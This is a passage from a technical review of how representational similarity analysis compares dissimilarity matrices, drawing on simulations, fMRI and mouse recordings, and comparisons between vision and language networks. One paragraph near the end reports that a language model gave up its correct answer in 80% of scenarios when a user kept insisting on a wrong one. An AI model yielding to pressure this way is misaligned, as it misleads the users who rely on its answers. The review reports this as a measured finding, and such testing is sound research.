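Schütt and colleagues tested more comparators, including rank correlations, and simulated more of the steps between neural activity and an RDM. Their true model was a layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. For each simulated person, they showed photographs to the network and created voxels by averaging the activity of nearby units, with a random weight between 0 and 1 for each of the layer's features. They converted the voxels' responses into a slow fMRI signal, added noise that was correlated over time and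 between overlapping voxels, and estimated the response to each image from the noisy signal, as with real data. They calculated cross-validated distances with noise rescaling from these estimates. The candidate models were 12 processing stages of AlexNet, including the true one.

The simulations for the comparator test used 10 subjects, 40 images and two repeats of each image. Each version ran 100 times, with new noise each time and, depending on the version, new subjects, new images or both. Every comparator scored the same simulated data.

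Whitened cosine was the most sensitive to differences between the models, followed by whitened Pearson correlation. The rank correlations matched or outperformed unwhitened Pearson correlation and unwhitened cosine, although they use less of the information in the RDM.

Unlike in the finger simulations, sensitivity here is not the share of correct choices. It is a signal-to-noise ratio:

variance of the models' average scores / average variance of each model's score across repeated simulations.

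The signal-to-noise ratio is high if the models' average scores are far apart and each score changes little from one simulated experiment to the next. It is related to accuracy, but accuracy can differ even when the ratio is the same. Suppose that two models score 0.5 and 0.4 on average, and that each score has a standard deviation of 0.1. If both scores always rise and fall by the same amount, for instance because some sets of images are harder for every model, the first model scores higher every time. If they vary independently, it scores higher only about 76% of the time. The ratio is the same in both cases, and would also be the same if the wrong model had the higher average. In their main simulations, however, Schütt and colleagues found that another stage significantly outscored the true one in only about 1.5% of cases, so a consistently wrong ranking was not the usual problem.

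The test also provides little evidence about ties, because RDMs from network layers and noisy measurements almost never contain them. The rank correlations included tau-a, tau-b, rho-a and the usual Spearman correlation, and all four performed similarly, but this is no reason to use tau-b or the usual Spearman correlation with category models.

Cross-validation needs at least two repeats, and the distances are noisiest with only two. In the main simulations, the signal-to-noise ratio roughly tripled when the number of repeats doubled, whereas doubling the number of images or subjects did not quite double it. The comparators could rank differently in an experiment with many repeats, where the exact sizes of the distances are more reliable.

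### Why ranks can keep up with Pearson's correlation

Replacing distances with ranks discards information, but whether this makes rank correlations perform worse than Pearson's correlation depends on the experiment. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte found this in *Representational models*, the 2017 comparison cited earlier in support of using ratios instead of ranks. They used the same three designs, with fingers, chords and images, and calculated cross-validated distances for all the comparators.

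With five fingers, Spearman's correlation was substantially less accurate than Pearson's and cosine. An RDM for five fingers has only 10 entries, and the two models put them in a similar order, so the models differ mostly in the sizes of the distances. With the chords and the images, Spearman's correlation did relatively well compared with Pearson's. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte suggest this is because some models in those designs predict a few very large distances.

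The large distances that dominate Pearson's correlation are also the ones that researchers measure least precisely. In the earlier example with 100 channels and two partitions, the standard deviation of a cross-validated distance rises from 0.2 when the true distance is 0 to 0.6 when it is 8. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 | Entry 6 | Pearson | Spearman |
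|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| Rival | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 0.980 | 0.943 |
| Data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | | |

The data match the true model except that noise has halved the largest distance. This error is enough to make Pearson's correlation higher for the rival model, even though that model has two other entries in the wrong order. Spearman's correlation is unaffected because the largest distance is still the largest.

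Ranks do discard information, so the best method that uses the distances can't be worse than the best method that uses only their order. But Pearson's correlation is not the best method that uses the distances. It treats all the errors as independent and equally large, and the resulting losses can be as great as the loss from using ranks. When Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte weighted each distance according to its precision and accounted for the correlated errors, accuracy in the two larger designs was about 10 percentage points higher than with the next-best RDM comparison. The AlexNet test shows the same pattern. The whitened measures did better than the rank correlations, while the unwhitened ones matched the rank correlations or did worse.

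It is less clear which flaw in Pearson's correlation matters more. The explanation based on a few large distances concerns errors of unequal size, but the later simulations suggest that correlated errors are the larger problem, and rank correlations don't correct for those. One unusual condition often causes both problems, because it produces many large distances whose errors are correlated. None of these simulations varied only the number of large distances, which would separate the two effects.

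### What averaging in voxels does to the distances

An RDM can be wrong even without noise, because a voxel mixes the responses of many neurons. Schütt and colleagues calculate the effect for voxels that add up all the features with independent random weights. Suppose that feature i differs by δᵢ between two conditions. A voxel with weights wᵢ then measures a difference of Σwᵢδᵢ, and the average of its square is

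Var(w) × Σδᵢ² + mean(w)² × (Σδᵢ)².

The first term is proportional to the true squared distance. The second depends only on the difference in total activity, which remains after averaging, whereas differences in opposite directions cancel out. For weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12 and the squared mean is 1/4, so the second term's coefficient is three times as large.

Take three conditions that produce responses of (2, 2), (4, 2) and (4, 0) in two features:

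| Pair of conditions | 12 | 13 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True squared distance | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Expected squared distance in voxels | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Conditions 1 and 3 are the farthest apart in neural activity but the closest together in the voxels, because their total activity is the same. No comparator can correct this, so the model has to predict the voxel measurements.

Schütt and colleagues scored AlexNet layers using RDMs that ignored how voxels average over features or over space, and some of these analyses systematically selected the wrong layer. This error did more harm than noise because the wrong layer had the higher average score, so more data would not have helped. Models with adjustable assumptions about the averaging did better when the researchers did not know how the voxels worked.

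Measurement may distort some pattern distances more than others. In *Validity of neural distance measures in representational similarity analysis*, Soto, Martin and colleagues simulated the responses of neural populations to realistic faces and passed them through 100 random measurement models. In each model, a voxel or an electroencephalography (EEG) channel recorded a weighted sum of the populations' firing rates. For each pattern distance, the researchers built one RDM from the neural responses and another from the measurements, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two.

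The inner product, which multiplies two patterns channel by channel and adds up the results, had the highest correlation. A version of Mahalanobis distance with a stabilized noise estimate came second, followed by city-block distance (the sum of the absolute differences between channels) and Euclidean distance. The other measures, including cosine and correlation distance, did relatively poorly. Noise reduced the scores, but the number of voxels made little difference. When the mixture of populations in each voxel was more uneven, most measures got worse but the inner product did not.

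Soto and colleagues recommend that researchers consider the inner product, but their test may favor it. The test compares each pattern distance with itself before and after measurement, so a measure scores well if the order of its values is preserved. Firing rates can't be negative, so a face that produces strong responses overall tends to have large inner products with every other face. Averaging preserves overall response strength, so it could preserve the order of the inner products even if it blurred finer differences between faces. An analyst who wants to know how well a region distinguishes two faces still needs a measure of the difference between them.

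Because the test uses Spearman's correlation, it also does not detect distorted ratios between dissimilarities, which would make cosine comparisons misleading. The best pattern distance may therefore depend on the comparator.

### When the true model is not among the candidates

In the model selection tests by Diedrichsen and colleagues and in the AlexNet comparator test, one of the candidate models is exactly right. Without noise, every comparator would give that model a perfect score, so comparators can disagree about the best model only because of noise or because another model also scores perfectly. The accuracies in these tests therefore measure how robust a comparator is to noise. They don't show which errors a comparator should penalize when every model is wrong, as is almost certainly the case for models of the brain. In the opening example, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations ranked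 different models first, and perfect data would not have resolved that disagreement.

The design remains common. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, also generate data from a layer of a neural network and include that layer among the candidates. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses a somewhat harder test, in which one instance of a network generates the dissimilarities and the candidates include a different instance of the same network. The simulation counts as a success only if some layer of the second instance correlates with the data more strongly than any layer of any other model, so mistakes are possible even without noise. The test doesn't rank comparators, because its purpose was to find which sets of faces best distinguish the models.

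Including the right model in the set does not guarantee that it will score best, either. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) uses one of 20 models to simulate people choosing the odd one out of three objects. It then fits all 20 models to those choices and scores them on new ones. A wrong model sometimes scores best, because fitting can adapt it to the choices. The study doesn't compare RDMs, but the same risk applies to an RDM analysis that adjusts the weights of a model's features.

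Schütt and colleagues note that mistakes would have been more common if the other models had performed more like the true one. Their candidate models were stages of a single network from 2012, and the models supplied with the images in the three-experiment test were also layers of a single convolutional network. Such layers can differ a great deal, since early ones respond to edges and later ones to whole objects. Researchers now often compare the best layers of several modern networks, whose RDMs may be much more alike. Neither test shows whether the comparators would rank in the same order for such similar models.

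## Brain recordings: what changes when the measure changes

Researchers don't know the true model behind a brain recording, so they have to test RDM comparators indirectly. They can check whether a comparator identifies the brain area that a recording came from, whether it gives consistent results when the same person repeats an experiment, or whether a conclusion holds when the measure changes. A comparator could do well on these tests and still favor the wrong model, because it might pick up a stable feature of the recordings, such as their noise, that is unrelated to how the region represents the stimuli.

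### Identifying areas of the mouse brain

Schütt and colleagues treated a large dataset as if it were the whole population, drew small experiments from it, and checked whether the conclusions from each one held in the full dataset. They did this with human fMRI and with calcium imaging in mice, which shows neurons' activity as changes in fluorescence. The mouse recordings came from six visual areas, which also served as the candidate models, so the correct model was the area that the sampled recordings came from.

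The test covered cosine and Pearson's correlation, each with and without whitening. Whitening helped on average, though not for every area. This result lends some support to the simulations, because the whitening formula assumes normal, equally large noise, which real neurons need not have.

The mouse data don't resolve whether rank correlations are preferable. Nili and colleagues favored ranks because a model's RDM usually lacks the distortions that measurement adds to the brain's RDM. The candidate RDMs for the mouse data came from the same recording technique as the data, so they contained the same distortions, and their distances should be linearly related to those in the data. A linear relationship is not guaranteed when the candidate is a neural network.

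### Agreement between repeated runs

*Using distance on the Riemannian manifold to compare representations* (Shahbazi, Shirali and colleagues, 2020) compared Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations with Euclidean distance, linear CKA and the Riemannian distance, which it introduced to RSA. It used two public fMRI datasets of people looking at objects.

They compared matrices of correlations between patterns and, separately, matrices of inner products. Replacing r with 1 − r in both matrices doesn't change the Pearson, Spearman, Kendall or Euclidean scores, so for these measures the results for correlation matrices also apply to RDMs of correlation distances.

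The Riemannian distance between two matrices A and B is

√Σ(ln σᵢ)²,

where the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B. If the matrices are identical, every eigenvalue is 1 and the distance is 0. The logarithms make the distance sensitive to proportional changes. Suppose there are only two conditions, and the correlation between their patterns rises by 0.09:

| Correlation between the patterns | Correlation distance | Riemannian distance between the two matrices |
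|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 0.09 | Falls from 1.00 to 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Rises from 0.90 to 0.99 | Falls from 0.10 to 0.01 | 2.30 |

Euclidean distance treats these changes as equal. The Riemannian distance is 18 times larger for the change in patterns that were already similar, because their dissimilarity falls to a tenth of its former value. Lin's method, described earlier, does almost the opposite by ignoring differences among very small distances, on the grounds that noise would hide them.

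The Riemannian distance requires more voxels than conditions, because otherwise A has no inverse. In a region with 316 voxels, it could be computed for 92 images but not for 1,000. When the matrices contain inner products, the distance also depends on the overall strength of the responses. rsatoolbox's *Riemannian Distances* describes a version that corrects for this by first fitting two parameters to the data, the model's scale and an amount of added noise.

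To test reliability, Shahbazi and colleagues built a matrix from each scanner run and compared all pairs of runs from the same person and region. Unrelated matrices have no standard distance, so they shuffled the condition labels and used the average distance after shuffling as a baseline. For example, if two runs are 3.0 apart and the average after shuffling is 3.8, their corrected similarity is 0.8. They then calculated how consistently the corrected similarities were above zero across people.

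For correlation matrices, the Riemannian distance was significantly more reliable than almost all the other measures in both datasets, and the results for inner products were similar. But noise that creates the same false structure in every run can also make a measure seem reliable.

The Riemannian distance also did best at telling regions apart. For each pair of regions, the researchers added up the similarity between runs within each region, then subtracted the similarities between runs from different regions. A positive score is meant to show that the regions have different representations, but a difference in noise can also produce one. Suppose two regions have the same true RDM and independent noise, and Pearson's correlation between runs is 0.64 in one region and 0.16 in the other. The expected correlation between runs from different regions is then √(0.64 × 0.16) = 0.32, which gives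 a score of 0.64 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.16. A comparator could therefore do well on this test partly because it responds to differences in data quality.

The study is less useful for choosing among the standard measures. In one simulation, Shahbazi and colleagues generated artificial voxels from the similarity structure of real visual regions, then tested whether each measure could distinguish two regions from a limited sample of voxels. With matrices of correlations, all the measures except the Riemannian distance performed about equally well.

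Another simulation did suggest a difference. The researchers planted a known structure in one part of an artificial brain and tried to find it with a searchlight analysis, which builds a separate matrix for the small sphere of voxels around each point. There were eight conditions, so each matrix had only 28 distinct entries. The Riemannian distance located the planted area more accurately than Pearson's correlation and Euclidean distance, but about as accurately as Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. This hints that rank correlations may work better than Pearson's in small matrices. But the reported tests compare each measure only with the Riemannian distance, so they do not show that Spearman's correlation is better than Pearson's.

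### Changing the pattern distance instead

Some studies of "similarity measures" vary the pattern distance and keep the comparator fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez, Ahlheim and colleagues (2019), in *Measures of Neural Similarity*, asked which pattern distance best describes what makes two brain states similar. They reasoned that a classifier, a program trained to tell from brain activity which stimulus a person saw, should confuse similar states more often. For each brain region, they calculated how accurately a classifier could separate each pair of stimuli, then used Spearman's correlation to compare these accuracies with the RDM from each pattern distance.

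They analyzed two existing fMRI studies. In one, 20 people categorized 16 geometric shapes, and in the other, 14 people judged the sizes of objects in 54 natural images. The table shows how several pattern distances compared with correlation distance, the usual choice. The values are z statistics, and positive ones mean that the distance agreed better with the classifier:

| Pattern distance | Geometric shapes | Natural images |
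|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | +12.1 | −5.2 |
| City-block | +10.5 | −10.4 |
| Cosine | +4.5 | −22.8 |
| Inner product | +4.1 | −29.5 |
| Mahalanobis | −3.2 | +10.3 |
| Mahalanobis with a stabilized noise estimate | No significant difference | +11.3 |

Some distances beat correlation distance in one column of this table, but none did in both. Within each study, the pattern of scores across the distances was similar between brain regions, with an average correlation of 0.95 in the study of shapes and 0.96 in the study of natural images. Between the two studies, the average correlation was −0.27.

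Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the brain's own measure of similarity may change with the task or the stimuli, but the amount of data is another possible explanation. Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of how noise covaries across voxels, and participants completed 16 scanner runs in the study of natural images but six in the study of shapes. The extra runs could have improved the noise estimate, and so the Mahalanobis scores, for natural images without any change in how the brain codes stimuli.

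The researchers also tested the distances without the classifier, using 8,640 sets of three natural images to check whether each distance placed the reference image closer to the image that matched its shape than to the third. Distances that did well on this test also tended to agree with the classifier on natural images (a correlation of 0.63), so the classifier alone probably does not explain that ranking. But both analyses used the same recordings, so the ranking may not hold in a new experiment.

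These results complicate the recommendation of Soto and colleagues, whose simulations of faces favored the inner product. In the study of natural images, the inner product fell further below correlation distance than any other measure in the table. However, Soto and colleagues were looking for the measure least affected by the scanner's distortions, while Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wanted the one that best predicts a classifier's mistakes.

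Changing the pattern distance doesn't always change the conclusion. *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* repeated its main brain analysis, which covered 19 people and four models, with Euclidean distance and cross-validated Mahalanobis distance in place of correlation distance. The results confirmed the original analysis. This is evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on which of these distances is used to compute the RDMs, but it leaves open whether another comparator would have changed the result.

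### Other reasons why model rankings disagree

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) write in *Only Brains Align with Brains* that different alignment measures rank models inconsistently, citing Soni and colleagues (2024) and Ahlert and colleagues (2024). "Alignment measure" is a broad term, so disagreement among such measures need not involve the ones used to compare RDMs.

In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared tests of how brain-like or human-like a vision model is. Most of the scores came from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that includes predictions of neural responses in several visual areas and comparisons with human and monkey behavior. Among 80 models with complete scores on 69 tests, the average correlation between tests was 0.198. The tests differed in their recordings, brain areas and tasks as well as in their scoring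 methods, so this low agreement is weak evidence about the effect of any one of these choices. The paper uses Spearman's correlation to compare the models' scores on two tests, not to compare RDMs.

Ahlert and colleagues also found that the overall ranking depends on how the benchmark combines its scores. Brain-Score averages the neural and behavioral scores, and its top two models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural score. Averaging each model's ranks instead produced an overall ranking that had a correlation of just 0.47 with the original. A model's place on such a benchmark therefore depends on several choices.

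RSA is also often compared with linear predictivity, which fits a regression to predict each voxel from a network's features. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* warns against treating predictive accuracy as a measure of similarity. A network may predict a brain region well even if the region's activity can't predict the network's features, whereas the RDM comparators in this report give the same score in both directions.

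Höfling and colleagues found that, with linear predictivity, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another individual's brain did in almost every region. With RSA, they saw no similar sign that the models had reached this level. Regression can reweight a network's features to fit the brain, while RSA takes the features as they are, so the result reflects that difference and is not evidence about Pearson's correlation versus Spearman's.

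### Pearson's correlation and 47 vision models

Recent studies use different comparators, and their robustness checks often change something else:

| Study | RDM comparator | Alternative analysis | Does it test the comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Höfling and colleagues | Pearson | Linear predictivity | No |
| Mehta and Bonner | Spearman | Regression from network features to brain responses | No |
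| *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* | WUC | Whitened Pearson, and a different pattern distance | Yes |

Höfling and colleagues compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings of 10 people watching short videos. They built the RDMs from correlation distances and compared them using Pearson's correlation. They chose each model's best layer using 1,000 videos and calculated the final scores on another 102, which give 5,151 entries per RDM. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models had the highest overall scores, but models with very different designs and training came close.

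To decide which differences mattered, they resampled the 10 participants and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the best model's average score. They called any model whose average fell within this interval "effectively equivalent" to the best one, and found several such models for most brain regions.

This rule can miss consistent differences. Suppose the best model's scores average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across the 10 people. The interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.34. A model that scored 0.02 lower in every person would average 0.28, so the rule would count it as equivalent. A paired test, which compares the two models' scores within each person, would detect the difference.

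The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of videos. Schütt and colleagues point out that researchers usually want their conclusions to apply to new stimuli as well as new people, which requires resampling both. But simply resampling both together counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose that differences between people contribute a variance of 1 to a model's score, differences between stimuli contribute 2, and noise contributes 3. The true variance is 6, but the estimates are approximately:

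| What the analyst resamples | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| People | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Stimuli | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Both together | 1 + 2 + 3 × 3 = 12 |

Schütt and colleagues correct this by doubling the sum of the first two estimates and subtracting the third, which here gives 2 × (4 + 5) − 12 = 6. The same method can estimate the variance of the difference between two models, and it works with any comparator.

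Höfling and colleagues addressed this by adding another requirement. A model of the primary visual cortex, for instance, should resemble each of the other visual regions about as much as the primary visual cortex does. They calculated each model's profile of similarity scores across regions and correlated it with the profile from human brains. Many models with equivalent scores on a region had very different profiles, and none matched the human profile as well as other people's brains did. The V-JEPA 2 models had high scores but low profile correlations for most regions.

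The finding that many models are equivalent could depend on the comparison measure. Whitened Pearson correlation was more sensitive than the ordinary version in the simulations, so it might separate some of these models, but linear predictivity can't show whether it would.

Switching from Pearson's correlation to Spearman's might change little. If the entries of the two RDMs are jointly normally distributed, the expected Spearman correlation depends only on the Pearson correlation:

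Spearman = (6/π) × arcsin(Pearson/2).

When RDM entries are roughly normally distributed, Pearson correlations of 0.30 and 0.35 correspond to Spearman correlations of 0.29 and 0.34. Since one always rises with the other, both measures rank the models in the same order, apart from sampling error. This may be why the 2025 study of scene perception found almost identical brain maps with the two measures. The ranking can change when the entries are far from normal, as with the category models in the 2014 comparison, whose RDMs contained only a few distinct values.

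### Spearman's correlation and coarsely trained networks

The choice of comparator may matter more for the networks that Mehta and Bonner trained on a few broad classes. In their plots of network responses, the classes were well separated after training on four classes but overlapped after training on 1,000. A network that separates its classes strongly may produce an RDM with small distances within classes and large ones between them, and these distances would be far from normally distributed. Pearson's correlation would give more weight to the size of the gap between the small and large distances, while Spearman's would give more weight to the order of the distances on either side of it. Ties are unlikely to matter, since they are rare in network RDMs.

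Mehta and Bonner also used Spearman's correlation to choose each network's best layer, on a separate set of images. Changing the measure could therefore change both the layer chosen for each network and the network's score. This could affect the claim that networks trained on eight classes match or exceed those trained on 1,000, especially where the scores are close.

The paper's regression analysis gave similar trends for the brain data, so the main finding is probably not just a product of comparing RDMs. But regression can shrink or enlarge the gap between classes to fit the brain data, so it does not show what result Pearson's correlation would have given.

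Their statistical tests deal more thoroughly with variation across participants and images. They resampled the images while keeping the participants fixed, and for the human data they also ran a paired test across the eight participants. In both tests, the same coarsely trained networks were significantly better than the 1,000-class network. But both tests used Spearman's correlation, so they can't show how much of the advantage depends on it.

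### WUC and finger movements after paralysis

*Stability of motor representations after paralysis* tests its choice of comparator directly. The participant, a woman with paralyzed hands, tried to press one finger at a time while electrodes recorded about 96 neurons per session in her posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning movements. To find out whether her brain still represented the fingers as an able-bodied person's does, the researchers compared her RDMs with the average RDM from fMRI scans of able-bodied people and with a model in which all the fingers are equally far apart. The equal-distance model represents the case where her brain had lost its earlier structure, or had adapted to a task that required keeping every finger distinct.

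The researchers say they chose the WUC over Pearson's correlation because it uses the meaningful zero of their cross-validated distances and accounts for the correlated errors between distances that share a finger. Whitened Pearson correlation also accounts for correlated errors, so only the use of the zero point favors the WUC over it.

The equal-distance model is another reason to use the WUC. Its entries don't vary, so its Pearson correlation with any RDM is undefined (0/0). The WUC is defined for both models, so the analyst can compare them directly. With whitened Pearson correlation, the analyst must instead test whether the able-bodied model's correlation is above zero.

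The WUC was significantly higher for the able-bodied model. The researchers report the same result with whitened Pearson correlation and with a different pattern distance designed for neurons' spike counts, so the conclusion that her brain had kept some of the usual finger structure does not depend on the zero point.

More surprisingly, her RDM resembled the able-bodied RDM for motor cortex even more closely than the able-bodied RDM for the area that her electrodes recorded from. Both able-bodied RDMs place the thumb far from the other fingers, but the motor cortex RDM separates those other fingers from one another more clearly. The two able-bodied RDMs therefore differ largely in the relative sizes of their distances, so rank correlations would be a poor choice for this comparison, as they were in the five-finger simulations.

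## Comparisons between neural networks with known differences

Researchers can create a known difference between two neural networks and check whether comparing their RDMs reveals it. For example, they can train the networks on different tasks or add a misleading cue to one network's training images. However, they don't always know how the difference should affect the RDMs.

### What changes without measurement noise

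Researchers can read a network's activations directly, and most networks respond identically each time they receive the same input. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* tested this by extracting one language model's emotion vectors with two software tools, and the two resulting RDMs had a Spearman correlation of 0.99999. Noise therefore doesn't inflate the distances, so the analyst doesn't need cross-validation to correct them.

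Numerical precision can still matter. An earlier study analyzed two larger models using 8-bit numbers. The emotion study repeated that analysis with 16-bit numbers, changing nothing else, and the correlation between the old and new results was only 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.22 for Mistral 7B. The vectors came from text that the models generated, so a small rounding difference could have changed the words and therefore the activations.

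The choice of stimuli accounts for more of the remaining uncertainty in comparisons between networks. Repeating an analysis on the same images gives the same scores, but the networks may rank differently on a new set of images. In a brain recording, an unusually large distance may be a measurement error, which is a reason to limit its influence by using ranks. In a network the distance is real, so the analyst has to decide whether it should dominate the score, as it can with Pearson's correlation.

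Another problem is a shared offset, a pattern of activity that a network adds to its response to every stimulus. Suppose two units respond to stimuli A, B and C with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and that a second network has the same responses plus 10 in the first unit:

| Pattern distance | Network | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Both | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cosine | Without the offset | 1 | 2 | 1 |
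| Cosine | With the offset | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

The offset does not change the Euclidean distances but reverses the order of the cosine distances, so Pearson's and Spearman's correlations between the two cosine RDMs are both −1. The analyst can prevent this by subtracting each unit's average across the stimuli before calculating the distances. The cosine distance between A and B then depends on which other stimuli are in the set.

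### Why normalizing an RDM leaves its correlations unchanged

For each of its twelve models, the emotion study averaged the activations for short passages about each of 21 emotions, then subtracted the mean of the 21 averages from each. It took the resulting vectors from the layer where they were most distinct and filled an RDM with the 210 cosines between them.

The twelve models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Among the instruction-tuned versions of five of the six, the Spearman correlations between RDMs ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of the sixth, Gemma-3 1B, had correlations of only about 0.2 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version.

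The activations of the Gemma base model were also extremely anisotropic, with an average cosine of 0.997 between its responses to unrelated neutral sentences. The linear correction mentioned earlier would subtract 1 minus the anisotropy from every entry of an RDM and divide by the standard deviation of the entries. To see why this can't change the correlations, suppose that the analyst replaces each entry x of one RDM with (x − a)/b, and each entry y of the other with (y − c)/d, where b and d are positive. The covariance becomes

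Cov(x, y) / (bd),

and the product of the two standard deviations is also divided by bd, so Pearson's correlation stays the same. Spearman's correlation stays the same because the entries keep their order.

The constants would matter for other comparators. Take two RDMs with entries (0.4, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.6, 1.0), from models with anisotropies of 0.5 and 0.8. The correction subtracts 0.5 from the first RDM and 0.2 from the second:

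| RDM comparator | Before subtracting | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.995 | 0.799 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Dividing by the standard deviations would then change only the Euclidean distance.

However, a change in the cosine would not show that the correction had worked. If anisotropy has changed the order of the distances, as the offset did in the example with A, B and C, the analyst has to correct the activations before building the RDM. One method removes the few directions in which the activations vary most. The emotion study did not try this. It recommends reporting anisotropy next to each score and treating scores as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about 0.95.

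Rounding may partly explain Gemma's anomaly. The study stored activations as 16-bit numbers, which keep only about three significant digits. If the activity common to all the emotions is much larger than the differences between them, subtracting it can leave mostly rounding error. The researcher could not determine how much of the anomaly came from limited precision. The model's deeper layers failed numerically altogether.

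The study reports a Spearman correlation of 0.813 and a Pearson correlation of 0.840 between Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. This difference of 0.027 is close to the 0.03 by which the Spearman correlations differed across the three pairs of smaller models, excluding Gemma. Rankings of such pairs should therefore use the same comparator throughout.

The researcher chose this pair because the models behave differently. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen gave up its correct answer in 80% of scenarios and Llama in 20%. Their similar RDMs suggest that this difference doesn't come from how the models arrange emotions. But the behavioral test used neutral facts, so there was little reason to expect the difference to appear in an RDM for emotions.

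### Separating families of vision models

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested whether similarity measures give higher scores to pairs of networks of the same kind. They compared 35 vision models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether the models had learned from labeled images. All the models were trained on ImageNet, and the comparison used 50 images from each of its 1,000 classes.

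They measured the separation between families with d-prime:

d′ = (mean score within families − mean score between families) / √(average of the two variances).

For example, if the scores within families are 0.7 and 0.9 and the scores between families are 0.3 and 0.5, the means differ by 0.4 and each standard deviation is 0.1, so d-prime is 4. They also calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models are much closer to their own family than to another. Their third measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a random pair from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families.

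| Method | How it compares two networks | d-prime | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Spearman's correlation between RDMs | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | Matches individual units, allowing a unit to be split among several partners | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | Rotates or reflects one network's patterns to fit the other's | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear prediction | Fits any linear mapping from one network's units to the other's | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

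RSA had the highest score on all three measures. Wu and colleagues suggest that flexible mappings do worse because they can remove the differences that distinguish the families.

The size of RSA's lead depends on the statistic. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a d-prime of 3.95 would imply an AUC of 0.997, well above the actual 0.93. One likely reason for the gap is that the researchers averaged d-prime over pairs of families but calculated the AUC from all the models together. A few very distinct families can raise the average d-prime even if others overlap. Some families are also small, such as the four supervised vision transformers, which provide only six within-family pairs.

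Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes models from the same family should be similar, although networks with different designs may arrive at similar representations. A measure could also do well by detecting something unimportant. They recorded the convolutional networks' responses after pooling over the image, but averaged the transformers' responses over image patches. This could make the families easier to tell apart even if they had learned similar things.

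Since Spearman's correlation was the only RDM comparator, the test doesn't show whether it is better than Pearson's. A follow-up by the same group, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), describes RSA as using Pearson's correlation between RDMs, but reports the same d-prime of 3.95 and silhouette score of 0.56 for the same 35 models. Two different comparators would be unlikely to match so exactly, so the papers may report a single analysis and describe it differently. Either way, the matching scores are not evidence that the comparators perform equally well.

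The 2026 paper also tests linear CKA, which had a d-prime of 3.91, and similarity network fusion, which combines seven measures. Fusion starts with one table of similarities between the models for each measure. It repeatedly updates each table using the others, giving most weight to each model's five nearest neighbors, so that links supported by several measures grow stronger. The fused table had a d-prime of 12.42, while averaging the tables did not produce a similar improvement. With fMRI responses from 10 visual regions in four people, fusion had a d-prime of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure.

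These increases probably overstate how much information the combination adds. Fusion makes the scores within a cluster more alike, which raises d-prime even if no pair changes rank. In the example with a d-prime of 4, changing the scores from 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.28, 0.32, 0.88 and 0.92 would raise it to 30. The fused table also grouped self-supervised convolutional networks with self-supervised transformers instead of with supervised convolutional networks. This may be a real similarity, but it shows that more than one grouping could serve as the standard.

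### Networks with planted differences

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) controlled the differences more directly in *ReSi*, a benchmark that tests 24 similarity measures on groups of networks. The groups differ from each other in a chosen aspect of training. Some learned from partly or completely random labels, some from images with artificial marks that revealed the label, and some from images altered to different degrees. Networks within a group differ mainly in their random starting point, so a good measure should rate them as more similar to each other than to networks in other groups.

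One of the measures is the size of the difference between two similarity matrices, which is a Euclidean comparator. The table shows how well it separated groups of one vision network, ResNet-18, compared with RSA and linear CKA. A score of 1 means perfect separation:

| Difference in training | RSA | Linear CKA | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marks that give away the label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
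| Altered images | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Euclidean distance may have detected random labels because they changed the overall strength of the activations, which RSA and CKA ignore. Simply comparing the average size of the activations also separated these groups perfectly, but did badly on the other two tests. So although ignoring scale helps when scale is irrelevant, it makes a measure worse at distinguishing networks that differ mainly in scale.

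The results vary with the type of network. With the language model BERT, Euclidean distance again did best for random labels, at 0.91 compared with 0.59 for CKA and 0.48 for RSA, but all three scored below 0.5 for the marks. Klabunde and colleagues found no measure that did best throughout. The scores in the table also depend on more than the RDM comparator, because the methods can fill their matrices differently. For example, linear CKA uses inner products, whereas RSA often uses correlation distance.

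### High correlations between networks that use different features

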